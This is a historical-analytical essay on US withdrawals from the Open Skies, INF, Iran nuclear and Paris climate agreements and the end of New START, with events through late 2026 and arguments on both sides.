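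A country planning a flight gave the host 72 hours' notice of its arrival. Its crew then presented a route, and the host could ask for changes but could put an area off limits only for flight safety. Host officials inspected the cameras and rode along. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, good enough to tell a tank from a truck. Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, roughly in proportion to its size, and could in principle make as many as it accepted. The quota was 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together.

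Both countries on a flight received the images, and any other member could buy a copy. This mattered most to countries without good spy satellites. Estonia, for instance, could get pictures of Russian bases that it was free to show to anyone, while the United States usually keeps its satellite images secret.

American officials had several complaints about Russia's conduct under the Open Skies Treaty. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. It refused flights within 10 kilometers of its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, which it treats as independent states. In September 2019 it turned down a flight over a large military exercise. It also named an airfield in Crimea, which it had seized from Ukraine, as a refueling stop, so that any country using it would seem to accept the annexation. The Trump administration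 also said Russia was using its flights to photograph American infrastructure for possible attacks.

In response, the United States began limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and overnight stops for Russian crews in 2018. The pressure may have had some effect, since Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team fly over Kaliningrad in February 2020. On May 22, the United States gave notice of withdrawal, although a 2019 law called for telling Congress 120 days beforehand. The Open Skies exit clause required six months' notice but did not require a country to claim that its supreme interests were at risk.

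France, Germany and other European governments said they shared American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision to leave Open Skies, and would stay in the treaty themselves. Supporters of the exit argued that American satellites already took better pictures, so the United States was paying for a system that mostly helped others. The allies replied, with good reason, that they were the ones the treaty was supposed to help.

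The US exit from Open Skies took effect on November 22, 2020, nineteen days after Joe Biden won the presidential election. As a candidate Biden had called the decision shortsighted, and the remaining members hoped he would reverse it. Russia asked the other members to promise in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington and would keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. They did not give the guarantees Russia wanted, and in January 2021 it announced that it would begin leaving. In May the Biden administration told Moscow that the United States would not return, because Russia had not gone back to full compliance. Russia's exit took effect on December 18, 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine.

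### Was leaving a broken treaty unreliable?

No court can make a nuclear power obey an arms control treaty. When one party cheats, the other can protest, suspend some of its own obligations, refuse further agreements or leave. The best argument that the INF exit was enforcement is that the United States had protested for more than five years, under presidents of both parties, while Russia went from testing the missile to deploying it. Coats judged that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while Russia quietly built the missiles. If he was right, staying would have given Russia what it wanted, and other governments would have learned that they could cheat on the United States with little consequence. Esper (2019), in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, called the exit "a direct result" of the violations. On this view, partners that comply have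 no reason to fear that the United States will leave their agreements because it left this one.

The best argument against leaving the INF Treaty is that, although Russia had cheated, the withdrawal gave it what it wanted. Russian officials had talked about leaving since 2007, and Russia could now build such missiles openly. On the day of the exit, Kimball (2019) objected in *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director* that leaving would not eliminate a single 9M729. Staying would also have been less dangerous than "breach" suggests. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, had written in 2017 that the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage. Trump had also cited China's missiles, but the United States would have faced those even if Russia had destroyed every 9M729.

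In the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, held back a new treaty on long-range weapons, and eventually got the radar torn down. The same patience might not have worked with the 9M729, because missiles on trucks are easier to move and hide from satellites than a giant radar in Siberia. Gorbachev also badly wanted new arms agreements, while Putin in 2018 wanted less that Washington was prepared to give.

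The US exit from the INF Treaty was enforcement if Russian compliance would have prevented it. Pompeo said in his ultimatum that it would, and NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply* (2019) records that the allies kept talking to Russia about its violation after December 2018. But Trump had announced the exit six weeks before the ultimatum and gave China as one of his reasons. Russia never complied, so nobody can know whether Trump would have stayed in the treaty if it had. The violation was real and gave the United States a sound legal reason to leave. The administration also wanted missiles in Asia, which probably made it more willing to use that reason and less interested in the compromise Russia offered in Geneva.

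The Open Skies withdrawal is harder to defend as enforcement than the INF withdrawal. The Russian restrictions covered small parts of a very large country, the United States had already imposed matching ones, and Russia had just eased one of them. Leaving hurt the allies more than it hurt Russia, which could still fly over Europe. The argument that satellites had made the flights redundant is reasonable, but it is about costs and would have applied even if Russia had fully complied.

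Governments considering a deal with Washington can also learn from the INF case that a treaty between two powers weakens when a third power outside it builds what they have given up, even if neither of them cheats. Russia and the United States both complained of this, and neither could persuade China to join.

### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons ended without a withdrawal. New START, which Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Biden and Putin extended it in 2021 for five years, the only extension it permitted. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the United States stayed in the treaty and kept to the limits, but it called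 the suspension legally invalid and withheld the data and notifications it owed Russia. This response was milder than the INF withdrawal and preserved the limits for three more years, but it did not bring Russia back to inspections.

In the fall of 2025 Putin offered to respect the New START limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to a Bulgarian site's account of agency reporting (Fakti.bg, *Reuters*, 2026), he also asked the United States not to upset the balance between the two countries' forces, particularly by building up its missile defenses. That condition affected Golden Dome, one of Trump's main military projects, which he had already ordered. Trump called Putin's offer "good", but his government never sent a formal answer.

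New START expired on February 5, 2026. That day Trump wrote that the United States and Russia should work on "a new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead of extending it, as The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports. Axios had reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi for talks on the war in Ukraine were considering an informal deal to observe the treaty's limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two militaries agreed to resume high-level contacts, which they had suspended in 2021.

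The United States had reasons to refuse Putin's offer. The offer would have restrained the United States without inspections to check on Russia, and while China was expanding its arsenal to more than 600 warheads. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an arrangement that ignored China's buildup would leave the United States and its allies less safe. Critics answered that a year of restraint would have done little harm and allowed time to negotiate. Unless Putin's condition on missile defense was serious, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, because the United States could not have expanded its deployed forces very far in one year anyway.

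Since then the three governments have disagreed about whose weapons a new treaty should cover. American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva on February 23 and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day. Washington wants China in any new treaty. The Kremlin says a new treaty must take account of British and French weapons. China insists that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, cut first. By August, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good," 2026) that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions.

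On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The leaders did not agree on any limits or announce a date for negotiations.

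Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the five main nuclear powers had already made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, along with a stronger one about disarmament. It adds that they have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without reducing any weapons. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. When he wrote, in December 2026, neither Russia nor China was formally negotiating with the United States on nuclear arms.

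## Why did the Iran nuclear deal last so short a time, and what did Iran conclude?

The United States kept its side of the Iran nuclear deal for two years and four months, from January 2016 to May 2018. International inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with the deal when Trump left it, whereas Russia's violation of the INF Treaty gave him a legal reason to leave that agreement. Three years later, Iran asked his successor, Joe Biden, to guarantee that the next president would not leave the deal again. Biden said he could not, and the talks on restoring the deal failed.

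### The bargain

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can produce fuel for power reactors, which is typically enriched to less than 5 percent, and material for nuclear weapons, which need about 90 percent. In late 2013 Iran had about 16,400 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for as many as eight weapons if enriched further. American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months.

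Iran reached the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on July 14, 2015. At the time, Iran would have needed an estimated two to three months to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. The deal's limits were meant to lengthen that to at least a year, for at least ten years.

| Subject | Limit or duty | Duration |
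|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | No more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium | 15 years |
| Natanz | No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Inspection | Daily access to Natanz | 15 years |
| Inspection | Monitoring of uranium mills | 25 years |
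| Weapons design | Ban on specified research | No end date |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, monitored all this. If it suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it could request access, and the deal allowed at most 24 days to settle any dispute. Iran also had to disable the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

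In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted most of their nuclear sanctions on January 16, 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done its part. The most powerful American sanctions shut foreign companies out of the American economy if they did business with Iran. Congress had written many of these sanctions into law, and Obama waived them rather than asking Congress to repeal them. The president had to renew each waiver every 120 or 180 days. The deal did not require the United States to seek repeal until October 2023.

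Iran took large physical steps at the start, including shipping most of its enriched uranium to Russia, while American sanctions relief depended on the president continuing to sign waivers. The deal had no withdrawal clause, so a government could leave without giving notice.

### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

On March 9, 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that they would regard any deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They warned that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". They also pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*). Marco Rubio, now secretary of state,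 was one of the signatories.

Obama accused the senators who signed the letter of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", as the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* reports. Seven Republican senators did not sign, according to The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses*. They included Bob Corker, who led the Foreign Relations Committee, and Dan Coats, who later became Trump's intelligence chief. It is fair to complain that the signers undercut their own government during a negotiation, but they were right about the president's power to abandon the deal, and Iran had their warning four months before it accepted.

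In May 2015 Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which gave it time to examine a deal before the president could lift sanctions. A deal would go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Obama could veto that resolution, so opponents would need two thirds of both houses to override him. A treaty would instead have required Obama to win the support of two thirds of the Senate. *American Reliability* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2018) observes that this arrangement let members of Congress vote against the deal without blocking it.

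In September 2015 the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. In the Senate, 58 members voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than needed. No Republican in either house supported the deal. Without a majority in either house, it could not have passed as a treaty or an ordinary law, so Obama had to choose between a political commitment and no deal. His administration argued that the deal's strength lay in verification and in the American ability to reimpose sanctions if Iran cheated. Iran's protection against an American breach was its ability to expand enrichment again.

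In *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief* (2019), the political scientist Holger Janusch expects such deals to become more common. He argues that polarization makes it harder to get treaties through the Senate, so presidents turn to instruments that their successors can easily drop. He argues that polarization also weakens the penalty for dropping them. He cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans opposed leaving the Iran deal and 29 percent supported it, but most Republicans, whose votes Trump needed, supported leaving.

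### Trump's reasons for leaving

The IAEA reported in January 2016 that Iran had carried out the required nuclear measures, and it found Iran in compliance in every later report up to February 2018. Brian Hook, a senior State Department official, said the same in March 2018. Iran had twice exceeded the 130-metric-ton limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and exported the excess both times. Three Congressional Research Service analysts, Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen (2018), describe these findings in *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*.

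The review act required the administration to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was justified. Trump stopped certifying in October 2017. He said Iran was not living up to the "spirit" of the deal and the relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. This let Congress use a fast procedure to restore the sanctions by simple majority, though the president could still veto the bill. Republicans controlled both houses, but Congress did not act.

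In January 2018 Trump said he would leave the deal unless Congress and the European allies fixed its "terrible flaws". He wanted immediate inspections wherever inspectors asked, an end to the expiry dates, and severe sanctions on Iran's missile program. He also wanted the allies to act against Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East. On May 8 he announced that the United States would leave and would restore all its sanctions within 180 days.

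The expiry dates were Trump's best argument against the deal. After ten years Iran could begin adding centrifuges, and after fifteen the caps on enrichment and stockpiles would end. Obama had acknowledged in a 2015 interview that by then Iran might need almost no time to make material for a bomb. Defenders of the deal answered that inspections and the ban on weapons research would continue, and that leaving in 2018 would bring the problem forward by many years. Iran's missiles and regional conduct were real concerns for Israel and the Gulf states, but the negotiators had deliberately kept them outside the deal, and ending the nuclear limits did not restrain them.

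Trump could also have left through the deal's own dispute procedure, but he would have had to show that Iran was violating the terms, and the inspectors' findings contradicted that. Britain, France and Germany had spent months negotiating a supplementary agreement to meet his demands. After Trump announced the withdrawal, an American official said the negotiators had come close to a deal. Trump predicted that Iran would eventually want "a new and lasting deal".

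### How Iran broke the limits

For a year after the United States withdrew, Iran kept to the nuclear limits while it waited for the Europeans, Russia and China to make up for the lost trade. Their governments condemned the American sanctions, but their companies and banks largely complied. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. A special European payment channel for trade with Iran completed only one transaction.

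On May 8, 2019, a year after Trump announced the US withdrawal, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said Iran would start reducing its compliance. He relied on paragraph 26 of the deal, in which Iran had stated that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". In July Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit and enriched to about 4.5 percent. It lifted limits on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In January 2020, two days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. Iran took these steps about every two months, announced each one and said it could reverse them, and inspectors stayed throughout.

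The larger expansions of Iran's nuclear program followed attacks on it. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the country's leading nuclear weapons scientist, parliament ordered the program to expand for as long as American sanctions lasted, as GZERO Media's *Is the Iran nuclear deal dead* recounts. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and cut back inspections in February. In April, after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent.

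Iran was closer to weapons-grade uranium than these percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If centrifuges removed only the others, they would have to remove about 809 atoms to reach 3.67 percent, 965 to reach 20 percent, 988 to reach 60 percent and 992 to reach weapons grade. Real centrifuges also lose some uranium-235, but the pattern is the same, so uranium at 60 percent needs little more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. By December 2020, before it began enriching to 20 percent, Iran needed only three to four months to make enough material for one weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

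### What Iran asked for in Vienna

Biden wanted to restore the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. European diplomats carried messages because Iran refused to meet the Americans directly. Iran asked for a legally binding commitment that the United States would not leave again. The American negotiators thought the demand understandable but said they could not bind the next administration.

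According to Responsible Statecraft's *Revealed* (2021), Iran then asked for much less. Unnamed Western and Iranian diplomats said that in May Iran wanted Biden to commit only to staying in the deal for the rest of his own term, as long as Iran complied. The White House refused, citing legal obstacles, and offered changes to the text that fell short of a legal commitment. A senior American official called this account misleading but did not identify an error in it.

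Iranians elected a hard-liner, Ebrahim Raisi, as president in June. Two days after the vote, the outgoing government's lead negotiator, Abbas Araghchi, still said Iran could not return to the deal without assurances against another exit, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Says It Needs Guarantee U.S. Won’t Quit Nuclear Deal Again*. His successor, Ali Bagheri Kani, returned to the broader demand and told European diplomats that a commitment of three or four years was no longer enough. He called the guarantee one of the main tasks of the next round, according to BloombergQuint's *Iran Wants U.S. to Guarantee It Won’t Again Leave Nuclear Accord*. Ali Shamkhani, the head of Iran's national security council, predicted that the talks would fail without a guarantee and wrote that Biden was not ready to give one because he was "lacking authority", according to Reuters' *Iran warns nuclear talks would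 fail unless Biden provides guarantees* (2021).

Shamkhani was right about Biden's authority. A president cannot take away a successor's power to impose sanctions. Congress could restrict that power by law, but a later Congress could change the law, and in 2002 Bush had withdrawn from a treaty approved by 88 senators after giving six months' notice. Robert Malley, Biden's envoy, said that diplomacy by its nature cannot offer guarantees, but that Biden did not intend to spend months negotiating a return only to withdraw. The National Interest's *Is the Iran Nuclear Deal Dead Without a U.S. Guarantee?* reports both his remarks and Senator Ted Cruz's prediction that any future Republican president was certain to tear up the deal.

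Biden could promise compliance for his own term, because he would be the one to keep the promise. In October 2021 he and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany issued a statement that he was committed to staying in full compliance if Iran did. Iran wanted a legal guarantee, not just a political assurance. Some European and Iranian officials suspected that Biden wanted to keep the threat of sanctions for later talks on a "longer and stronger" deal. If so, he was protecting his bargaining power by withholding the assurance that Iran most wanted. The legal obstacle may also have been real, since a binding agreement could have meant a fight in Congress.

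Iran needed assurance in advance because fear of another American exit could deter investment even if Biden's successor stayed in the deal. Sanctions relief produces income only if foreign companies invest, and a company deciding whether to build a factory or sign a ten-year oil contract has to guess whether the next president will restore sanctions. If companies expected another exit, Iran would give up its enriched uranium at once and get little trade in return. The relief would also raise hopes at home that new sanctions could dash. Responsible Statecraft argues that for this reason Iran's leaders could rationally prefer a bad but stable economy to relief that might not last.

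### Substitutes for a guarantee

Nasser Hadian, a political scientist at the University of Tehran, told officials under both Rouhani and Raisi not to waste time seeking assurances. In *Iran's Priorities at Nuclear Talks*, he argues that a statement from Biden would mean nothing to Trump or a like-minded Republican, and that the Senate would not approve a treaty. He preferred a physical safeguard, in which Iran would store its new centrifuges and extra enriched uranium under IAEA seal instead of destroying or exporting them. If the United States left again, Iran could break the seals and quickly resume. In exchange, Iran could accept a couple of extra years on some limits or more inspections.

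This would have worked like the notice period in the missile example at the start of this history. It would have reduced the harm to Iran from an American exit, so Iran could have accepted a less reliable partner, though it would not in itself have made an exit less likely. It might also have deterred a future president, who would know that Iran's nuclear program would advance rapidly if the United States left. Washington would have given up a lot, because Iran would have stayed closer to a bomb than the 2015 terms allowed, and an American opponent of the deal could have cited the stored machines as a reason to leave.

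Iran also wanted compensation for sanctions damage, which its government estimated at more than $240 billion. Hadian thought that Biden could not pay it for domestic political reasons, but that credit might work as a substitute. French President Emmanuel Macron had proposed $15 billion in credit lines in 2019. None of these ideas produced an agreement.

The talks faced other obstacles besides the guarantee. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia held them up by demanding written assurance that Western sanctions would not affect its trade with Iran. Iran wanted the United States to stop listing its Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization, and Biden refused. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. By the end of the year, Iran had violently suppressed mass protests and was supplying Russia with attack drones, which made a deal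 much harder for Biden to defend.

### Bombing and the return of UN sanctions

Trump returned to office in 2025, restored his policy of heavy economic pressure and opened talks with Iran that April. On June 12, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate duty to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists the next day, two days before a planned sixth round of talks. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on June 22, and a ceasefire began two days later. UA.News' *Iran wants guarantees that talks with the US are serious* reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. How much of the uranium survived the attacks is unknown.

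The deal's provision for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback, remained available until October 2025. Normally a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under snapback, if a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

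The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020. Nearly all the other Council members rejected the attempt because, in their view, Washington had lost the right to enforce the deal when it left. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, after offering to delay it if Iran resumed talks with Washington, restored inspections and accounted for its stockpile. The sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, arguing that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits.

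### What Iran has asked for since

In January 2026 Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said the June attacks had come during negotiations and asked what guarantee there was that Iran would not be attacked during talks again, according to TRT Haber's *İran, ABD ile müzakereye açık olduğunu yineledi* ("Iran Reiterates That It Is Open to Negotiations with the US"). New talks began in February, and on February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a wider war. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

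The two governments reached a memorandum on June 17, after mediation by Pakistan and Qatar. The terms reported in News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026) differ from those of 2015 in ways that suit a party that feared another American withdrawal. Both sides promised not to attack each other. Talks on a final deal would begin only after the United States had started to lift the blockade, allow oil exports and release frozen funds, and Iran had started to let commercial ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had to keep its nuclear program as it was until the final deal, but did not have to cut it back. A binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal, which might have prevented another argument like the one over whether the 2015 resolution had made the nuclear deal binding.

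Fighting resumed in early July. Each government accuses the other of breaking the truce, and Araghchi, now foreign minister, says Washington ended the memorandum by violating a key provision. Janusch suggested in 2019 that Trump felt no duty toward agreements he had not negotiated but seemed loyal to his own. The collapse of an agreement from his own second term counts against relying on that distinction, but the evidence is inconclusive because the two governments dispute who broke the agreement first.

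In October Araghchi asked for "credible guarantees" against attack before new negotiations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran FM demands 'credible guarantees' for renewed US talks*, whereas in 2021 he had wanted protection against renewed sanctions. i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) relayed a press report from the end of the month that China and Russia would act as guarantors of a new deal. Both were parties to the old deal and did little to make up for the American exit in 2018. Their guarantee would be worth more to Iran if they promised specific trade or military support.

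Iran has also become less willing to give up its uranium. In November Araghchi ruled out sending its uranium enriched to 60 percent abroad, though in 2015 Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. The Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports an interview in which he asked what use a deal would be if it lasted only two months before war resumed. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment.

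That month Iran set seven conditions for negotiations on its nuclear proposal, including sanctions relief, the release of frozen assets and war reparations, according to Dunya News' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US* reports that the United States wants any initial talks to cover the nuclear program and wants assurances that ships can pass safely through Hormuz. The two governments were still exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan at the end of November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

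### How much did the 2018 exit cause?

There is strong evidence linking the American withdrawal to Iran's first breaches. Iran complied for more than three years, including one year under renewed American sanctions, and then broke the limits one at a time, citing the withdrawal. If both sides had kept to the deal, Iran could not lawfully have held any uranium enriched to 60 percent in 2025, because the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent until 2031.

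The US exit explains only part of what came later. Killings, sabotage and Iran's own parliament pushed enrichment to 20 and then 60 percent, and Iran chose to continue after Biden had offered to return to the deal. Israel had opposed the deal from the start and might have attacked even if the United States had stayed, particularly after the regional war that began in October 2023 weakened Iran's allies. Iran also had a record of hiding nuclear work from inspectors, so there was mistrust on both sides before 2018.

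Iran's demand for a guarantee can be traced more directly to the US exit, since its negotiators cited the exit repeatedly and European diplomats thought the concern legitimate. The negotiators had a bargaining interest in stressing it, but they also gave up likely sanctions relief by holding out for a guarantee. Since June 2025, the effects of the exit have been harder to separate from those of the attacks, which Iranian officials now mention more often. Iran still saw some use in talking to Washington, and it negotiated with Biden in 2021 and with Trump in 2025 and 2026. But it now wants the United States to carry out its side of a deal first, and it is much less willing to give up anything it could not quickly get back.

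## How did the United States come to leave the Paris Agreement twice?

Five months after the Iran deal, the Obama administration concluded another agreement that it could not have got through the Senate. On December 12, 2015, almost every government adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to limit global warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and if possible to 1.5°C. The United States has since joined it twice and left it twice, each time by presidential decision, without a vote in Congress.

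### A text written to avoid the Senate

The Paris Agreement builds on the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty under which governments report their emissions and negotiate further measures. President George H. W. Bush sent the convention to the Senate, which approved it unanimously. Bill Clinton signed the next agreement, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but many senators objected that it required no emission cuts from China or India, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) recounts.

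The negotiators in Paris wanted the United States to join and knew that Republicans controlled Congress. In June 2015 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, told African delegates that the deal had to be worded so that it would not need a vote in Congress, because "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse" (AP's *French foreign minister* (2015)).

They solved this by making the procedure binding and the targets voluntary. Under Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, every party must prepare a national target that it "intends to achieve", submit a new one every five years, and pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it. A party that misses its target has not broken the agreement. The Obama administration held that the president could accept the agreement alone because its binding parts were consistent with agreements the United States had already approved.

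This plan nearly failed because the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts in emissions, where earlier drafts had said "should". Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explains that "shall" would have created a legal obligation, which American officials apparently thought would require the approval of two thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses. Secretary of State John Kerry said the United States would not support the agreement unless the word changed. After hurried talks with China, India and others, a clerk read out the correction in a list of typographical errors, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*, quotes a Malaysian negotiator who complained afterward that "the U.S. gets what it wants".

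American critics objected to joining the agreement without the Senate's approval as much as to the agreement itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Obama's Plan to Avoid Senate Review of the Paris Protocol* argued that commitments with large domestic effects should go to Congress, and above all to the Senate. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, called the agreement a planning document that the next president "could simply tear up", in remarks quoted by AIP, the American Institute of Physics. He was right about the president's power, as were the 47 senators who had made the same point about a nuclear deal in their March 2015 letter to Iran's leaders.

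### Why the first exit took effect the day after an election

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement bars a party from giving notice of withdrawal until it has been a member for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice. A state therefore cannot leave within four years of joining.

The agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, four days before Trump won his first election. On June 1, 2017, he announced that the United States would leave, and in August his administration told the UN in writing that it would do so as soon as it was eligible. World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement* explains that a country could not give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and that withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The administration gave notice on the first possible day, November 4, 2019, and the exit took effect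 on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Joe Biden won. The exit fell so close to an election because the agreement had entered into force in the week of the previous one and the minimum wait to leave was four years, the length of a presidential term.

Trump could have left the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from the 1992 climate convention, because a state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement. The convention's own three-year wait before a state could give notice had ended in the 1990s. Notice in June 2017 would have taken the United States out of both by the middle of 2018, but Trump did not withdraw from the convention in his first term.

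| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 3, 2016 | Obama accepts the agreement |
| November 4, 2016 | First membership begins |
| November 4, 2019 | First notice of withdrawal |
| November 4, 2020 | First exit takes effect |
| January 20, 2021 | Biden accepts the agreement |
| February 19, 2021 | Second membership begins |
| January 27, 2025 | Second notice of withdrawal |
| January 27, 2026 | Second exit takes effect |

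The dates up to 2021 come from the treaty records of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, and the last two come from the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice to the other parties. Biden's acceptance restarted the three-year wait before the United States could give notice of withdrawal, but the wait ended in February 2024, so Trump could give notice in the first week of his second term.

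The United States belonged to the Paris Agreement for exactly four years, was out for 107 days, and then belonged for another four years and eleven months. It had a president who wanted to be in the agreement for only a little over four of its almost nine years as a member.

The waiting period delayed the legal exit by a year, but it did not make the administration cooperate in the meantime. In 2025, while the United States was still legally bound, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's climate office, and the administration sent no delegation to that year's climate summit in Brazil. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency withheld American emissions data from the UN for the first time. Carbon Brief counts this as a breach of the climate convention, which also requires this reporting.

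### Trump's reasons and the replies

In 2017 Trump argued that the agreement unfairly burdened American workers and businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* reports that he offered to reopen the negotiations or make a new "transaction". He and other critics also complained that the agreement required too little of other big polluters.

That complaint has some basis in the text. Article 4 urges developed countries to cut their total emissions but only encourages developing countries, including China, to move toward such targets over time. Defenders of the agreement could answer that both passages are advice and that each government sets its own target. They could also point out that the United States has produced nearly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will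 hurt world* (2026).

The cost argument is weaker, because the American target was not binding. Trump could have dropped it, along with the federal rules meant to meet it, and stayed in the agreement. His administration avoided federal measures to cut emissions for the three years before it could leave.

A better argument for leaving is that Article 4 provides for raising targets but not for lowering them. It states that each new target will go further than the last, and that a party may adjust an existing one "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". A president who wanted weaker targets could have stayed and ignored these expectations, but that would have been less candid than leaving, and every new submission would have brought accusations of bad faith.

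The second time, Trump again called the agreement "very unfair". On the day the exit took effect, a White House spokeswoman, Taylor Rogers, said that it had "wasted hard-earned taxpayer dollars, and stifled economic growth". The complaint about money had some basis, since earlier administrations had pledged climate aid to poorer countries and Trump canceled $4 billion of it. But he could have canceled the aid without leaving, because the agreement never fixed how much any one country had to give. Foreign leaders replied that the United States would fall behind as other countries moved to cheaper, cleaner energy. That market forecast could turn out wrong, but this alone would not make the exit useful.

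### Other governments stayed

No other government followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. When the first exit took effect, Britain, France, Italy and Chile issued a joint statement with the UN climate secretariat about the duty to protect the planet. Nearly all countries also stayed after the second exit, including Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is politically close to Trump (The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026)). American states, cities and companies kept working on their own climate plans during Trump's first term.

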